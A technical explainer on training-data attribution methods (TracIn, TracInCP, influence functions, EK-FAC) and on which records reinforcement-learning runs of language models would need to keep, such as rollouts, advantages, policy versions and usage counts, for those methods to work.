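# What training-data attribution needs from reinforcement-learning training logs

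## Attribution by gradients, and the records a reinforcement-learning run could keep

Training-data attribution estimates how much individual training examples changed a chosen measure of a model's behaviour. People use it to find mislabelled or poisoned data, trace the source of an odd answer, and pick better data for the next run. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) divides the methods into those that retrain the model on altered data and compare the results, and those that use gradients, taken either along the training run or at its end. Retraining a large language model once per example is infeasible, so attribution for these models has to use gradients, and most gradient methods need some record of the training run. Reinforcement learning makes that record harder to keep because the model generates its own training data during the run.

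### How one update works

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, a long list of numbers written $\theta$. The loss $\ell(\theta,z)$ measures how badly the model does on an example $z$. The gradient $\nabla\ell$ is the list of slopes, one per weight: how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. Training moves the weights a little way against the gradient, over and over. Each step uses a minibatch $B_t$ (a small batch of examples) and a learning rate $\eta_t$, which scales the step. In plain stochastic gradient descent, or SGD,

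$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta_t\sum_{z\in B_t}\nabla\ell(\theta_{t-1},z).$$

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step. Runs usually save only a few, so most of the intermediate $\theta_t$ are gone by the end.

Gradients are attractive for attribution because the sum in that formula gives each example its own share of the step, $-\eta_t\nabla\ell(\theta_{t-1},z)$. Let $f(\theta)$ be the target function, the quantity whose change we want to explain, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. The dot product of $\nabla f$ with an example's share then estimates how much that example changed $f$ at that step. The hard part is working out what happens to that effect during all the later steps.

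Language models seldom train with plain SGD, though. The usual choice is Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of past gradients (the first moment, $m$) and one of past squared gradients (the second moment, $v$). With $g_t$ for the minibatch gradient at step $t$ and all operations taken weight by weight:

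$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t=\frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t},\qquad \hat v_t=\frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t},\qquad \theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Both averages start at zero, and the hatted versions correct for that in the early steps. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Together, $m$ and $v$ make up the optimizer state, which holds two extra numbers for every weight in the model. AdamW (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017, *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*) keeps the same two averages but also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, separately from the gradient-based update.

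Two weights with the same current gradient can therefore move by very different amounts. If $\hat m=0.01$ for both, but $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is 0.01 for one and 1 for the other, the first moves a hundred times as far. An example also keeps affecting step sizes long after the step that used it. At Kingma and Ba's default settings ($\beta_1=0.9$, $\beta_2=0.999$), a gradient's contribution to the average $m$ halves about every 7 steps, and its square's contribution to $v$ halves about every 700.

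### The question is a counterfactual

"How much did this example matter?" needs a comparison, and the standard one is with a run that lacked the example. Write $\mathcal A(D)$ for the weights that a training procedure $\mathcal A$ produces from a dataset $D$. The leave-one-out effect of removing $z$ from the whole run is

$$\Delta_{\text{run}}(z)=f\big(\mathcal A(D\setminus\{z\})\big)-f\big(\mathcal A(D)\big).$$

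One can also leave the dataset alone and remove a single use of $z$, at step $s$, with every other minibatch as it was. If $\theta_T$ are the real final weights and $\theta_T'$ the ones that this altered run would reach,

$$\Delta_s(z)=f(\theta_T')-f(\theta_T).$$

*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) sets out both quantities, with the loss on a test example as $f$. Its whole-run version subtracts in the opposite order, so the sign is reversed. An example that the run visits in three passes over the data has one whole-run effect and three single-use effects. The three single-use effects add up only approximately to the effect of removing all three uses, since the model may learn from a later use what it would have learned from an earlier one.

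Timing matters for the same reason. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early text on quantum computing, which influences the final model less if many similar texts follow it. They estimated the influence of each batch in a run of Pythia-410M, a small language model, and found that it was high very briefly at the start, stayed low for a long time, and then rose gradually towards the end. These estimates come from their own approximation, not from retraining, but they are a good reason not to treat two copies of a text as interchangeable when they appear at different points in training.

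Everything else in the comparison has to stay the same. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the architecture, the training algorithm, the rest of the training set and even the random seed can change an example's influence considerably. If a rerun removes the example and also uses a new seed, the result combines the effects of both changes, and the seed's effect may well be larger.

### One step of reinforcement learning

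In reinforcement learning for language models, the model produces answers and learns from their scores. The literature calls the model the policy, $\pi_\theta$, since it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). One step goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from a list.
2. Generate several responses to each prompt with the current weights. Each response is a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group.
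3. Score every rollout. The grader may be a rule that checks the final answer or a separate trained reward model.
4. Turn the rewards into advantages, which express how much better or worse than expected each rollout did.
5. Update the weights on the rollouts, in one minibatch or several.

*DAPO* (2025), an openly released training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, samples 16 rollouts for each of 512 prompts and splits these 8,192 rollouts across 16 updates. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) sampled 64 rollouts per question and made a single update after each round of sampling.

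Most current update rules descend from proximal policy optimization, or PPO, by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. For each token, PPO takes the ratio $\rho$ of the token's probability now to its probability under the policy before the update, and maximises a clipped objective, averaged over tokens:

$$\rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token}\mid\text{context})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token}\mid\text{context})},\qquad L=\mathbb E\Big[\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big)\Big]$$

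Here $\hat A$ is the token's advantage and $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. If the advantage is positive, the update makes the token more likely, but once the token is more than 1.2 times as likely as it was under the old policy, the objective is flat and the token's gradient is zero. If the advantage is negative, the gradient is zero once the ratio falls below 0.8. So some tokens of a rollout in a minibatch may contribute no gradient, and identifying them requires the denominator of the ratio, which is the token's probability under the old policy. With one update per round of sampling, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the ratios are all 1 at the time of the update, so clipping has no effect.

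PPO usually gets its advantages from a second network that predicts the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization, GRPO, which keeps the clipping and drops that network. It compares each rollout with the rest of its group of $G$:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

When the reward comes only at the end, every token of rollout $i$ gets the same $\hat A_i$. If four rollouts score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, each reward equals the mean, so each advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, but a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The group's reward term then has no gradient.

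A zero-advantage group can still affect training. The original GRPO objective penalizes drift from a reference model on every rollout, whatever its reward, though *DAPO* omits this penalty. The group also takes up places in the batch, which dilutes the average gradient. And under Adam, the weights keep moving even when the gradient is zero, because the running average $m$ still holds earlier gradients.

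Groups also complicate the counterfactual. If we remove the one success from the group above and recompute the advantages, the three failures all have zero advantage and stop contributing to the policy gradient. Keeping the original advantages leaves their contributions unchanged. Both are reasonable readings of "without this rollout", and they can give quite different answers. Some systems have no groups. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) samples one rollout per prompt and subtracts the mean reward of the whole batch. Removing a rollout therefore shifts every other rollout's advantage, but by less than 0.01 in a batch of 128 with rewards of 0 or 1.

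### Why a list of prompts is not a dataset

In supervised training, the questions and answers are in a file before the run begins. A table in *DeepSeekMath* shows that supervised fine-tuning draws both from a fixed distribution, while GRPO draws only the questions from one and samples the answers from the current policy. The same prompt therefore gets different answers and rewards at step 10 and step 900, and may produce a gradient the first time but not the second. Filters may also discard rollouts before any update. *DAPO*, for example, drops groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples more. The list of prompts alone doesn't show which answers were sampled, how they were rewarded, or whether they contributed to an update.

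Earlier attribution methods assume a fixed dataset, and *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning breaks this assumption. The problem is not only one of record-keeping, because a rollout changes the policy, which changes later rollouts. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tries to trace this effect.

### What a run could write down

The table lists the candidates. Its last column gives the prospects of rebuilding a record that nobody saved.

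| Record | What it pins down | Could one rebuild it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and rollout identifiers, in order of use | What entered which update, and how often | From seed and code, if nothing depended on the model or on timing |
| Rollout text or tokens | The content of the training data | Roughly at best |
| Rewards and grader version | The score, and what produced it | By grading again, if the same grader survives |
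| Advantages | Sign and size of each push | By arithmetic, from all the rewards in the comparison |
| Sampling log-probabilities | How likely each token was when the model generated it | Approximately |
| Policy version | Which weights generated the rollout | Not reliably in asynchronous training |
| Filter decisions | What the run generated but never used | Only if the filter's inputs survive |
| Checkpoints | The weights at chosen steps | By recomputing the run |
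| Optimizer state | $m$ and $v$ at chosen steps | By recomputing the run |
| Seeds and code version | Random choices and exact arithmetic | No |

Much of this is already in memory during an update, whether or not anyone saves it to disk. In *torchtune* (2026), a PyTorch library for fine-tuning, the sampler returns responses with their token log-probabilities, and the trainer adds rewards, advantages and masks.

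Disk space is a weak reason not to keep the rollouts. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) describes an archived run of a 4-billion-weight model, with 1,000 steps of 256 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt, or about 4.1 million rollouts. If every rollout had reached 6,144 tokens, the length limit in later training on the archive, the token IDs would take up roughly 100 gigabytes at four bytes each. One checkpoint with optimizer state for a model that size takes up about 40 gigabytes (two bytes per weight, plus four for each of its two running averages). The text of the entire run therefore takes less space than three such checkpoints, while saving the complete state at all 1,000 steps would take about 40 terabytes.

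It is better to store a response as tokens than as text. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) point out in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that converting a response to text and back can yield a different token sequence. The stored log-probabilities then no longer line up with the tokens.

Those log-probabilities raise a problem of their own, because one program usually generates the rollouts and another computes the gradients, and the two disagree slightly even with identical weights. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) traces this to floating-point arithmetic, in which the order of additions changes the rounding. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to the two programs choosing different parts for the same token. Hu, Zhang and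 colleagues therefore store the sampler's probability with each rollout, since recomputing it later may not give the same value. *T1* (2026), a system for training agents that work in a computer terminal, instead recomputes the probability on the training side and uses that value in the PPO ratio. A log column called "old log-probability" could therefore hold either value. Li and colleagues also warn that if the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens before drawing, the probability it reports may not be the one it drew from.

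The policy version matters because many systems now generate and train at the same time, so a rollout may come from weights several updates old. In *FlashREINFORCE*, one batch can mix several versions. *Motif 3* (2026), a language model's technical report, describes tagging every rollout with its version. One tag per rollout may not be enough, because in *Li²SAO* (2026) an unfinished rollout pauses while new weights arrive and then continues under them. Guessing the version from the step number would also be unsafe. The guess would be wrong mostly for long responses, which are more likely to finish after a weight update. In logs from *DORA* (2026), another asynchronous system, rollouts one version behind had a median of 1,495 tokens, against 1,015 for up-to-date ones.

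Graders also change. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative form of GRPO that retrains the reward model during the run, partly on the policy's newer outputs, and replaces the reference model each time. The same response could earn different rewards early and late in the run, so a stored reward is hard to check unless the grader's version is stored with it.

Saving only the seeds and code, then rerunning the training to recover the other records, can work for a run on one machine with deterministic arithmetic. It is doubtful for the systems above, because a tiny rounding difference can change one sampled token and every token after it. In asynchronous training, which rollouts land in which batch also depends partly on which worker finished first, and no seed controls that.

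## TracIn: replacing a full training record with a few checkpoints

TracIn scores a training example by how much the loss on a chosen test example fell at the steps that used the training example. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced it in two versions. The exact version needs the weights and the usage record (which examples entered which update) at every step. The practical version needs only a few checkpoints, but it assumes that training uses all examples equally often, as supervised training usually does. Reinforcement learning with filtering usually violates this assumption.

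### From a change in loss to a dot product

Start with plain SGD on one example at a time. Let $\ell(\theta,z')$ be the loss on a test example $z'$, which here just means the example whose outcome we want to explain. (If the target function $f$ is the log-probability of an answer, the loss on that answer is $-f$, so a fall in loss is a rise in $f$.) Step $t$ uses the single example $z_t$ and moves the weights from $\theta_{t-1}$ to $\theta_t$. The idealised influence of $z$ on $z'$ is the total fall in loss over the steps that used $z$:

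$$\text{TracInIdeal}(z,z')=\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\big[\ell(\theta_{t-1},z')-\ell(\theta_t,z')\big].$$

Each step belongs to exactly one example, so a sum over all training examples counts every step once. The intermediate losses cancel, which leaves

$$\sum_{z}\text{TracInIdeal}(z,z')=\ell(\theta_0,z')-\ell(\theta_T,z').$$

So the scores sum to the total reduction in the loss on $z'$ from the start to the end of training. Some scores may be negative, for examples whose steps increased that loss.

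This definition doesn't extend to minibatches. If a step uses 500 examples, the change in loss belongs to all of them jointly, and there is no obvious way to split it. A first-order approximation gets around this. For a small step, the loss changes by roughly its gradient times the movement of the weights:

$$\ell(\theta_t,z')\approx\ell(\theta_{t-1},z')+\nabla\ell(\theta_{t-1},z')\cdot(\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}).$$

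SGD moves the weights by $-\eta_t\nabla\ell(\theta_{t-1},z_t)$. Substituting that in gives

$$\ell(\theta_{t-1},z')-\ell(\theta_t,z')\approx\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(\theta_{t-1},z_t)\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_{t-1},z'),$$

with an error that shrinks with the square of the learning rate. With a minibatch, the movement is a sum of such terms, one per example, so each example gets its own dot product. Adding these up over every step that used $z$ gives TracIn:

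$$\text{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_{t:\,z\in B_t}\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(\theta_{t-1},z)\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_{t-1},z').$$

(If the update averages over the minibatch instead of summing, divide each term by the batch size.)

An example's idealised influence can depend on when the model trains on it. Suppose a model has one weight, starting at 0, and trains with a learning rate of 0.5 on two identical examples, one after the other. Each example has loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, and the test loss is the same function. The first copy moves the weight to 0.5 and the second moves it to 0.75, so the test loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125 and then to about 0.031. The idealised influence is therefore 0.375 for the first copy and about 0.094 for the second. The first-order version gives 0.5 and 0.125, both a third too high because the steps are very large.

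If we remove either copy and rerun training, the weight ends at 0.5 and the final loss is 0.094 higher. The leave-one-out effects are therefore equal, and together they account for well under half of the total improvement. TracIn divides up the fall in loss that actually happened. It doesn't follow an update's effect through later steps or account for whether a later example would have made up for that update's absence.

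Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage of TracIn. If a dataset contains many near-copies of an example, deleting one may change nothing, even if the copies together matter a lot. That is a fair argument when the goal is to find where a behaviour came from, but someone deciding whether to delete a single rollout still wants the leave-one-out number. The order of training examples can also affect scores severely. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that exact TracIn may give identical examples scores that differ by several orders of magnitude.

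### What the exact version needs

Computing the formula requires a record of the learning rate $\eta_t$, the minibatch $B_t$ and the weights $\theta_{t-1}$ for every step. The first two take up almost no space, but a copy of a 4-billion-weight model for each of 1,000 updates takes 8 terabytes, even without the optimizer state.

If the target is known before training starts, the run can compute each dot product as it goes, so those weights don't have to be stored. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) uses a very similar method, dividing each step's change in loss among the examples in its batch by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a total among contributors. To first order, the result is the same as TracIn computed at every step. On GPT-2, a small language model, the first-order estimate of a step's loss change was generally within 10%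 of the true change, and the computation hardly slowed training when there was enough GPU memory.

Often, though, the target only becomes known after the run, when someone notices an odd answer. *Traceprop* (2026), a system that stores compressed per-example gradients during training, points out that the Shapley method could then replay training from saved checkpoints, but would lose much of its speed advantage. Exact TracIn still needs the weights from training, even with compressed gradients. These replace the training example's gradient in each dot product, but computing the new target's gradient at $\theta_{t-1}$ takes the weights from that step.

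### The checkpoint version

TracInCP, the practical version, uses $k$ checkpoints saved at steps $t_1,\dots,t_k$:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla\ell(\theta_{t_i},z)\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_{t_i},z').$$

The formula no longer includes the condition $z\in B_t$, so it doesn't depend on which examples the run used or when. Pruthi and colleagues derive it by assuming that training visits each example exactly once between consecutive checkpoints and that the learning rate $\eta_i$ stays constant in between. The formula evaluates each example's single use in an interval at the checkpoint that ends the interval.

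In ordinary supervised training, the first assumption is easy to meet. Each pass over the data, or epoch, visits every example once, so saving a checkpoint at the end of each epoch is enough. Pruthi and colleagues add that the assumption is needed only for the scores to add up to roughly the total fall in loss, and that TracInCP is useful even without it. They also suggest that ignoring the order of the data is in a sense an improvement, since another run would have a different order. In the toy case, a single checkpoint at the end gives both copies the same score, about 0.031. Hammoudeh and Lowd agree that TracInCP comes closer to an example's expected influence, and cite work in which it routinely outperformed exact TracIn.

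TracInCP is better for studying how an example tends to affect models trained this way. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) describes how tests of attribution methods often go further and average scores over several training runs to reduce noise. But explaining what happened in one particular run requires the order and the counts, which the formula leaves out.

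The assumption of a constant learning rate gives less trouble. In one of their image tests, Pruthi and colleagues got similar results when they weighted all checkpoints equally and left the learning rate out. (A constant learning rate doesn't make every weight's step size constant under AdamW, and Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that ignoring the optimizer was the main mismatch between attribution formulas and real training.)

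### Filtering makes usage unequal

In reinforcement learning with filtering, saving a checkpoint after each pass over the prompt list doesn't make the first assumption hold, because a filter like *DAPO*'s may drop a prompt's whole group before the update. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, draws 12 candidate prompts for every place in the batch and generates 16 completions for each prompt. It keeps only groups with mixed rewards, up to the number of places in the batch, so at least 11 of every 12 prompts drawn for a step contribute nothing to it.

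In *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), training a 1.5-billion-weight model with this kind of filter took 2.93 million rollouts, against 737,000 with uniform sampling. If both runs trained on the same number of rollouts, the filter discarded about three quarters of what the model generated. The paper's own method avoids this waste by predicting which prompts the model can partly solve and drawing those, but it therefore draws some prompts more often than others. The size of this imbalance depends on a setting that controls how quickly old results lose their influence on the predictions.

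Other systems vary the number of rollouts instead. The method in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) starts with two rollouts per prompt. In each later round, it keeps the half of the remaining prompts whose rewards vary most and generates twice as many new rollouts for each as in the previous round. After the default four rounds, half the prompts in a batch have 2 rollouts, a quarter have 6, an eighth have 14 and the last eighth have 30. Rollouts can also be reused later. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) stores correct responses, and if every new response to a prompt is wrong, it replaces one of them with a stored correct one.

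Suppose we apply TracInCP to such a run, with a learning rate of 0.1 and two checkpoints. For each of two prompts we compute the dot product of its gradient with the gradient of the target. It comes to 2 and 2 for prompt A, and 3 and 1 for prompt B. TracInCP gives them equal credit:

$$A:\ 0.1\,(2+2)=0.4,\qquad B:\ 0.1\,(3+1)=0.4.$$

Then we find the usage record. The run used A three times in the first interval and once in the second. It drew B in the first interval but discarded it, and used it once in the second. If $n_i(z)$ is the number of times that interval $i$ used $z$, the natural correction is to multiply each term by that count:

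$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,n_i(z)\,\nabla\ell(\theta_{t_i},z)\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_{t_i},z').$$

| Prompt | Dot products | TracInCP | Uses per interval | Score with usage counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2 | 0.4 | 3, 1 | 0.1 × (3×2 + 1×2) = 0.8 |
| B | 3, 1 | 0.4 | 0, 1 | 0.1 × (0×3 + 1×1) = 0.1 |

The tied scores now have a ratio of eight to one. B's dot product of 3, the largest of the four, no longer counts because no update in its interval used B.

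B can easily have a large gradient at the first checkpoint even if the filter had just rejected it, because a prompt's difficulty for the model can change between the filter's decision and the checkpoint. Suppose the model failed B on every attempt early in the interval, so the filter dropped the group, but had learned to solve it sometimes by the checkpoint. Conversely, a prompt that was useful early in the interval may be fully solved by its end. Its fresh rollouts then all earn the same reward, so TracInCP assigns it no influence for that interval.

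The corrected scores still hold each prompt's gradient fixed within an interval. This approximation is mild for a labelled image, where only the weights change between uses, but much rougher for a prompt, because each use brings new rollouts with new rewards. If A's three groups in the first interval had dot products of 5, 1 and −2, their sum would be 4 instead of 6, and A's score should be 0.6. Saved rollouts and advantages would let us compute a separate gradient for each use, though still with the checkpoint's weights. Within a single round of PPO, the approximation is unnecessary if the run keeps its intermediate weights. Hu, Wu and colleagues apply TracIn within a single round, to one fixed buffer of rollouts at a time.

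### What TracInCP can say without a usage record

The uncorrected 0.4 for B can be read as the influence B would have had if training had visited it at each checkpoint. Pruthi and colleagues note this interpretation of TracInCP. It allows one to score examples that were never in the training set, as long as one remembers that they had no part in producing the checkpoints. The same applies to a prompt that the filter discarded.

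Even without a usage record, we can estimate which prompts would push the model towards the target if it trained on them at these checkpoints. This is useful for choosing data for the next run, or for checking whether a filter has been discarding prompts that would have helped. It can also identify prompts that may have caused an unwanted behaviour, though someone would then need to check whether the run ever trained on them. The scores can't show that B contributed as much as A to the current model.

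In reinforcement learning, visiting a prompt means generating rollouts, so the answer to the hypothetical question depends on which rollouts are scored. Scores from fresh rollouts at each checkpoint describe what the model would have learned from its own attempts at that point. If the rollouts were saved elsewhere in the run, the scores instead describe the effect of training on those particular texts, which the checkpoint might rarely have produced.

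### What the tests have measured

The 2020 tests used small image classifiers. In one, Pruthi and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small labelled images, changed 10% of the labels to the most plausible wrong answer, and trained a network on the result. They then ranked every image by its influence on its own loss, expecting the mislabelled ones near the top. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images with TracInCP, but less than 50% with the two rival methods, influence functions and representer points.

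That result is good for cleaning data, but it is weak evidence about attribution in general. When the training and test examples are the same, each dot product is the squared length of one gradient. The test therefore shows that mislabelled images have large gradients, but it shows little about whether a score predicts one example's effect on another. The checkpoints also fell at the ends of epochs, so every example had been used equally often between them.

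On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the network was small enough to compute TracIn at every update, which made it possible to check the first-order approximation. Across 100 test images, the predicted change in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change. This supports the approximation for a whole minibatch over one step, but it doesn't test how the method splits the change among the examples in the batch or what happens to the effect later.

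Later tests on language models have been less favorable to TracIn. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-weight model on each of two mixtures of four small datasets, then retrained it without each dataset in turn. In both mixtures, the most influential dataset had the same task and answer format as the test, but TracIn gave the highest rank to the dataset with the same task and a different format. Unequal usage is unlikely to explain this, because the four datasets in each mixture were the same size and were used in the same short run.

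Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a language model invented facts and checked whether attribution could find the documents that stated them. In the task where each fact assigned a constant output to a made-up function, standard TracIn recovered fewer than 35% of the right documents. This was partly because a token's gradient shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident of it, even if that token states the fact. When they replaced the loss with one that removes this shrinkage and kept only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens, a layer-by-layer variant of TracIn found nearly all the right documents. Better training records would not have fixed standard TracIn's poor recovery. The new loss also has a drawback for anyone reconstructing a particular run, because its gradients are not the ones that updated the weights.

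### Which checkpoints to keep

In the MNIST tests, Pruthi and colleagues compared TracInCP with exact TracIn for different choices of checkpoint. Checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling fast were more informative than the same number spaced evenly. A single checkpoint from the middle of training matched exact TracIn better than the last one did, because gradients are small once the loss has flattened out. They advise saving checkpoints more often when the loss is falling quickly, and avoiding the very start of training, when the loss fluctuates, and anything after convergence. On CIFAR-10, the checkpoint from epoch 30 turned up more mislabelled deer and frogs, while the one from epoch 150 turned up more mislabelled trucks.

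*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) follows the advice and keeps three checkpoints from points where the validation loss dropped substantially. *Gradient-Based Data Valuation Improves Curriculum Learning for Game-Theoretic Motion Planning* (2026), which ranks driving scenarios for training a motion planner, uses only the final checkpoint. Using a single checkpoint is common but risky. In *MathaMAGICal* (2026), gradient dot products from one checkpoint had almost no correlation with the results of retraining a 152-million-weight language model on altered data.

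The 2020 advice needs some adapting for reinforcement learning, where the training loss is a poor guide to progress. In GRPO the advantages in each group add up to zero, so at the first update after sampling, when all the probability ratios are 1, the reward part of the objective is about zero however good or bad the model is. The average reward on a fixed set of test prompts is a better signal, and the target function is better still if it is known in time. If it isn't, it is probably safest to save checkpoints more often while the test reward is climbing. Each checkpoint should include a count of how often each prompt has reached an update since the previous checkpoint. These counts take a few bytes per prompt and would have been enough to distinguish A from B.

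## Influence functions: one final checkpoint and a fixed dataset

Influence functions use only the final weights to estimate the effect of removing a training example, whereas checkpoint sums such as TracInCP add up terms from several points in the run. An influence function treats training as finding the weights that best fit a dataset, and estimates how those weights would shift if the dataset changed slightly. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the idea from statistics into deep learning. The method needs very little of the training record, but it assumes that the final weights minimise a fixed loss over a fixed dataset, and reinforcement learning has neither.

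### The formula

Let $R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i\ell(\theta,z_i)$ be the average loss over $n$ training examples, and $\hat\theta$ the weights that minimise it. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, and call the new minimum $\hat\theta_\epsilon$. The slope is zero there, so

$$0=\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\nabla\ell(\hat\theta_\epsilon,z)\approx\nabla R(\hat\theta)+H(\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta)+\epsilon\nabla\ell(\hat\theta,z).$$

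$H$ is the Hessian of $R$, the matrix of its second derivatives, which measures how quickly the slopes change as the weights move. The term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero because $\hat\theta$ is a minimum, and this is where the derivation relies on training having converged. Solving for the shift gives $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\hat\theta,z)$. Removing $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/n$, so the leave-one-out effect on the target function is

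$$\Delta_{\text{run}}(z)\approx\frac1n\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\hat\theta,z).$$

Computing the target gradient $\nabla f$ requires only the final weights, so we can choose the target long after training. Computing the example's gradient $\nabla\ell$ also requires the example itself.

The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. Koh and Liang describe it as the other examples' resistance to the removal. Suppose the curvature is 10 along one weight and 0.1 along another, and the example's gradient is 1 along both. If the target depends only on the first weight, with slope 1, the product of the three factors is 0.1. If it depends only on the second, with the same slope, the product is 10, because moving that weight barely changes the loss on the rest of the data. A plain dot product of the two gradients would be 1 in both cases.

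$H$ is an average over the whole training set, but a random sample can approximate it. Koh and Liang estimated the product $H^{-1}\nabla f$ without writing out the matrix. For a simple classifier on MNIST, they got accurate results from 50,000 random draws, fewer than the 55,000 training images. The method therefore requires the final weights, the examples to be scored and a representative sample of the training data, but not earlier checkpoints, the optimizer state or the order in which the data was used.

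The scores therefore don't depend on when each example was used in training. In the earlier toy run, the formula gives both identical copies the same effect on the test loss, 0.031, but the true leave-one-out effect is 0.094. If training had continued until the weight reached the minimum at 1, both scores would correctly be zero, since either copy alone would eventually bring the weight to 1.

### What the estimates measure in a neural network

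A neural network's loss usually has many minima, and training often stops before reaching any of them. $H$ may then have no inverse or have negative curvature in some directions. Koh and Liang handled this with damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. On a small image network that had not converged, their predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of retraining. However, the network had only 2,616 weights, and the retraining started from its final weights rather than from scratch.

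Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, looked for the source of the mismatch in larger networks. They split the gap between influence estimates and retraining from scratch into five parts. The three largest came from starting at the final weights, from damping and from incomplete training. Errors in the approximation itself were much smaller. They concluded that influence functions give a fairly accurate answer to a different question, which they called the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. With $\theta_s$ for the weights where training stopped and $h(\theta,x_i)$ for the model's outputs on training input $x_i$, it is

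$$\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_i D\big(h(\theta,x_i),h(\theta_s,x_i)\big)-\epsilon\,\ell(\theta,z)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta_s\|^2.$$

The first term penalises changes to the model's outputs on the training inputs, measured by the Bregman divergence $D$. The second rewards a higher loss on $z$, and the third keeps the weights close to their original values. So the PBRF describes what happens if we make the finished model slightly worse on $z$ while changing everything else as little as possible.

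To test this, Bae and colleagues deleted single random examples and compared the predicted changes in test loss with those from retraining from scratch and those from the PBRF. For a small fully connected network on MNIST, the correlation was −0.55 with retraining and 0.98 with the PBRF. For ResNet-20, a deeper image network, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.81. They used only 20 deletions per network, so the exact correlations are uncertain, but the contrast is large. They also argue that the PBRF is good enough for many practical purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. That seems right, but the PBRF describes the finished model and can differ a lot from the result of training without the example.

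More recent work has kept this interpretation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the original formula as performing poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as the remedy. *Steering by Influence* (2026) also uses the PBRF to justify damped influence scores when the model's parameters are not at a minimum.

### How EK-FAC and TRAK change the inputs

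For a model with 4 billion weights, the Hessian would have 16 billion billion entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) made the calculation practical for models of up to 52 billion weights with an approximation called EK-FAC. The paper replaced $H$ with the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$, which never has negative curvature for the usual language-model loss, and treated each layer separately. EK-FAC finds the main directions of variation in a layer's inputs and in the gradients at its outputs, then measures the curvature along combinations of the two. If one side of a layer is four times as wide as the other, EK-FAC stores 5.25 numbers per weight. For simplicity, the paper covered only the multilayer-perceptron layers, which hold most of the weights, and left out attention.

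EK-FAC has to be fitted only once per model. The fit uses training texts as inputs but samples the next tokens from the model's own predictions instead of using the actual ones. The sample used to estimate curvature therefore needs the right contexts but no labels or rewards. Scoring an example still requires its real text.

Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) rather than retraining, and left open how well the PBRF captures what happens during training. They expected their method to miss large reorganisations inside the network. They also studied only pretrained models, even when the answer they wanted to explain came from a fine-tuned assistant.

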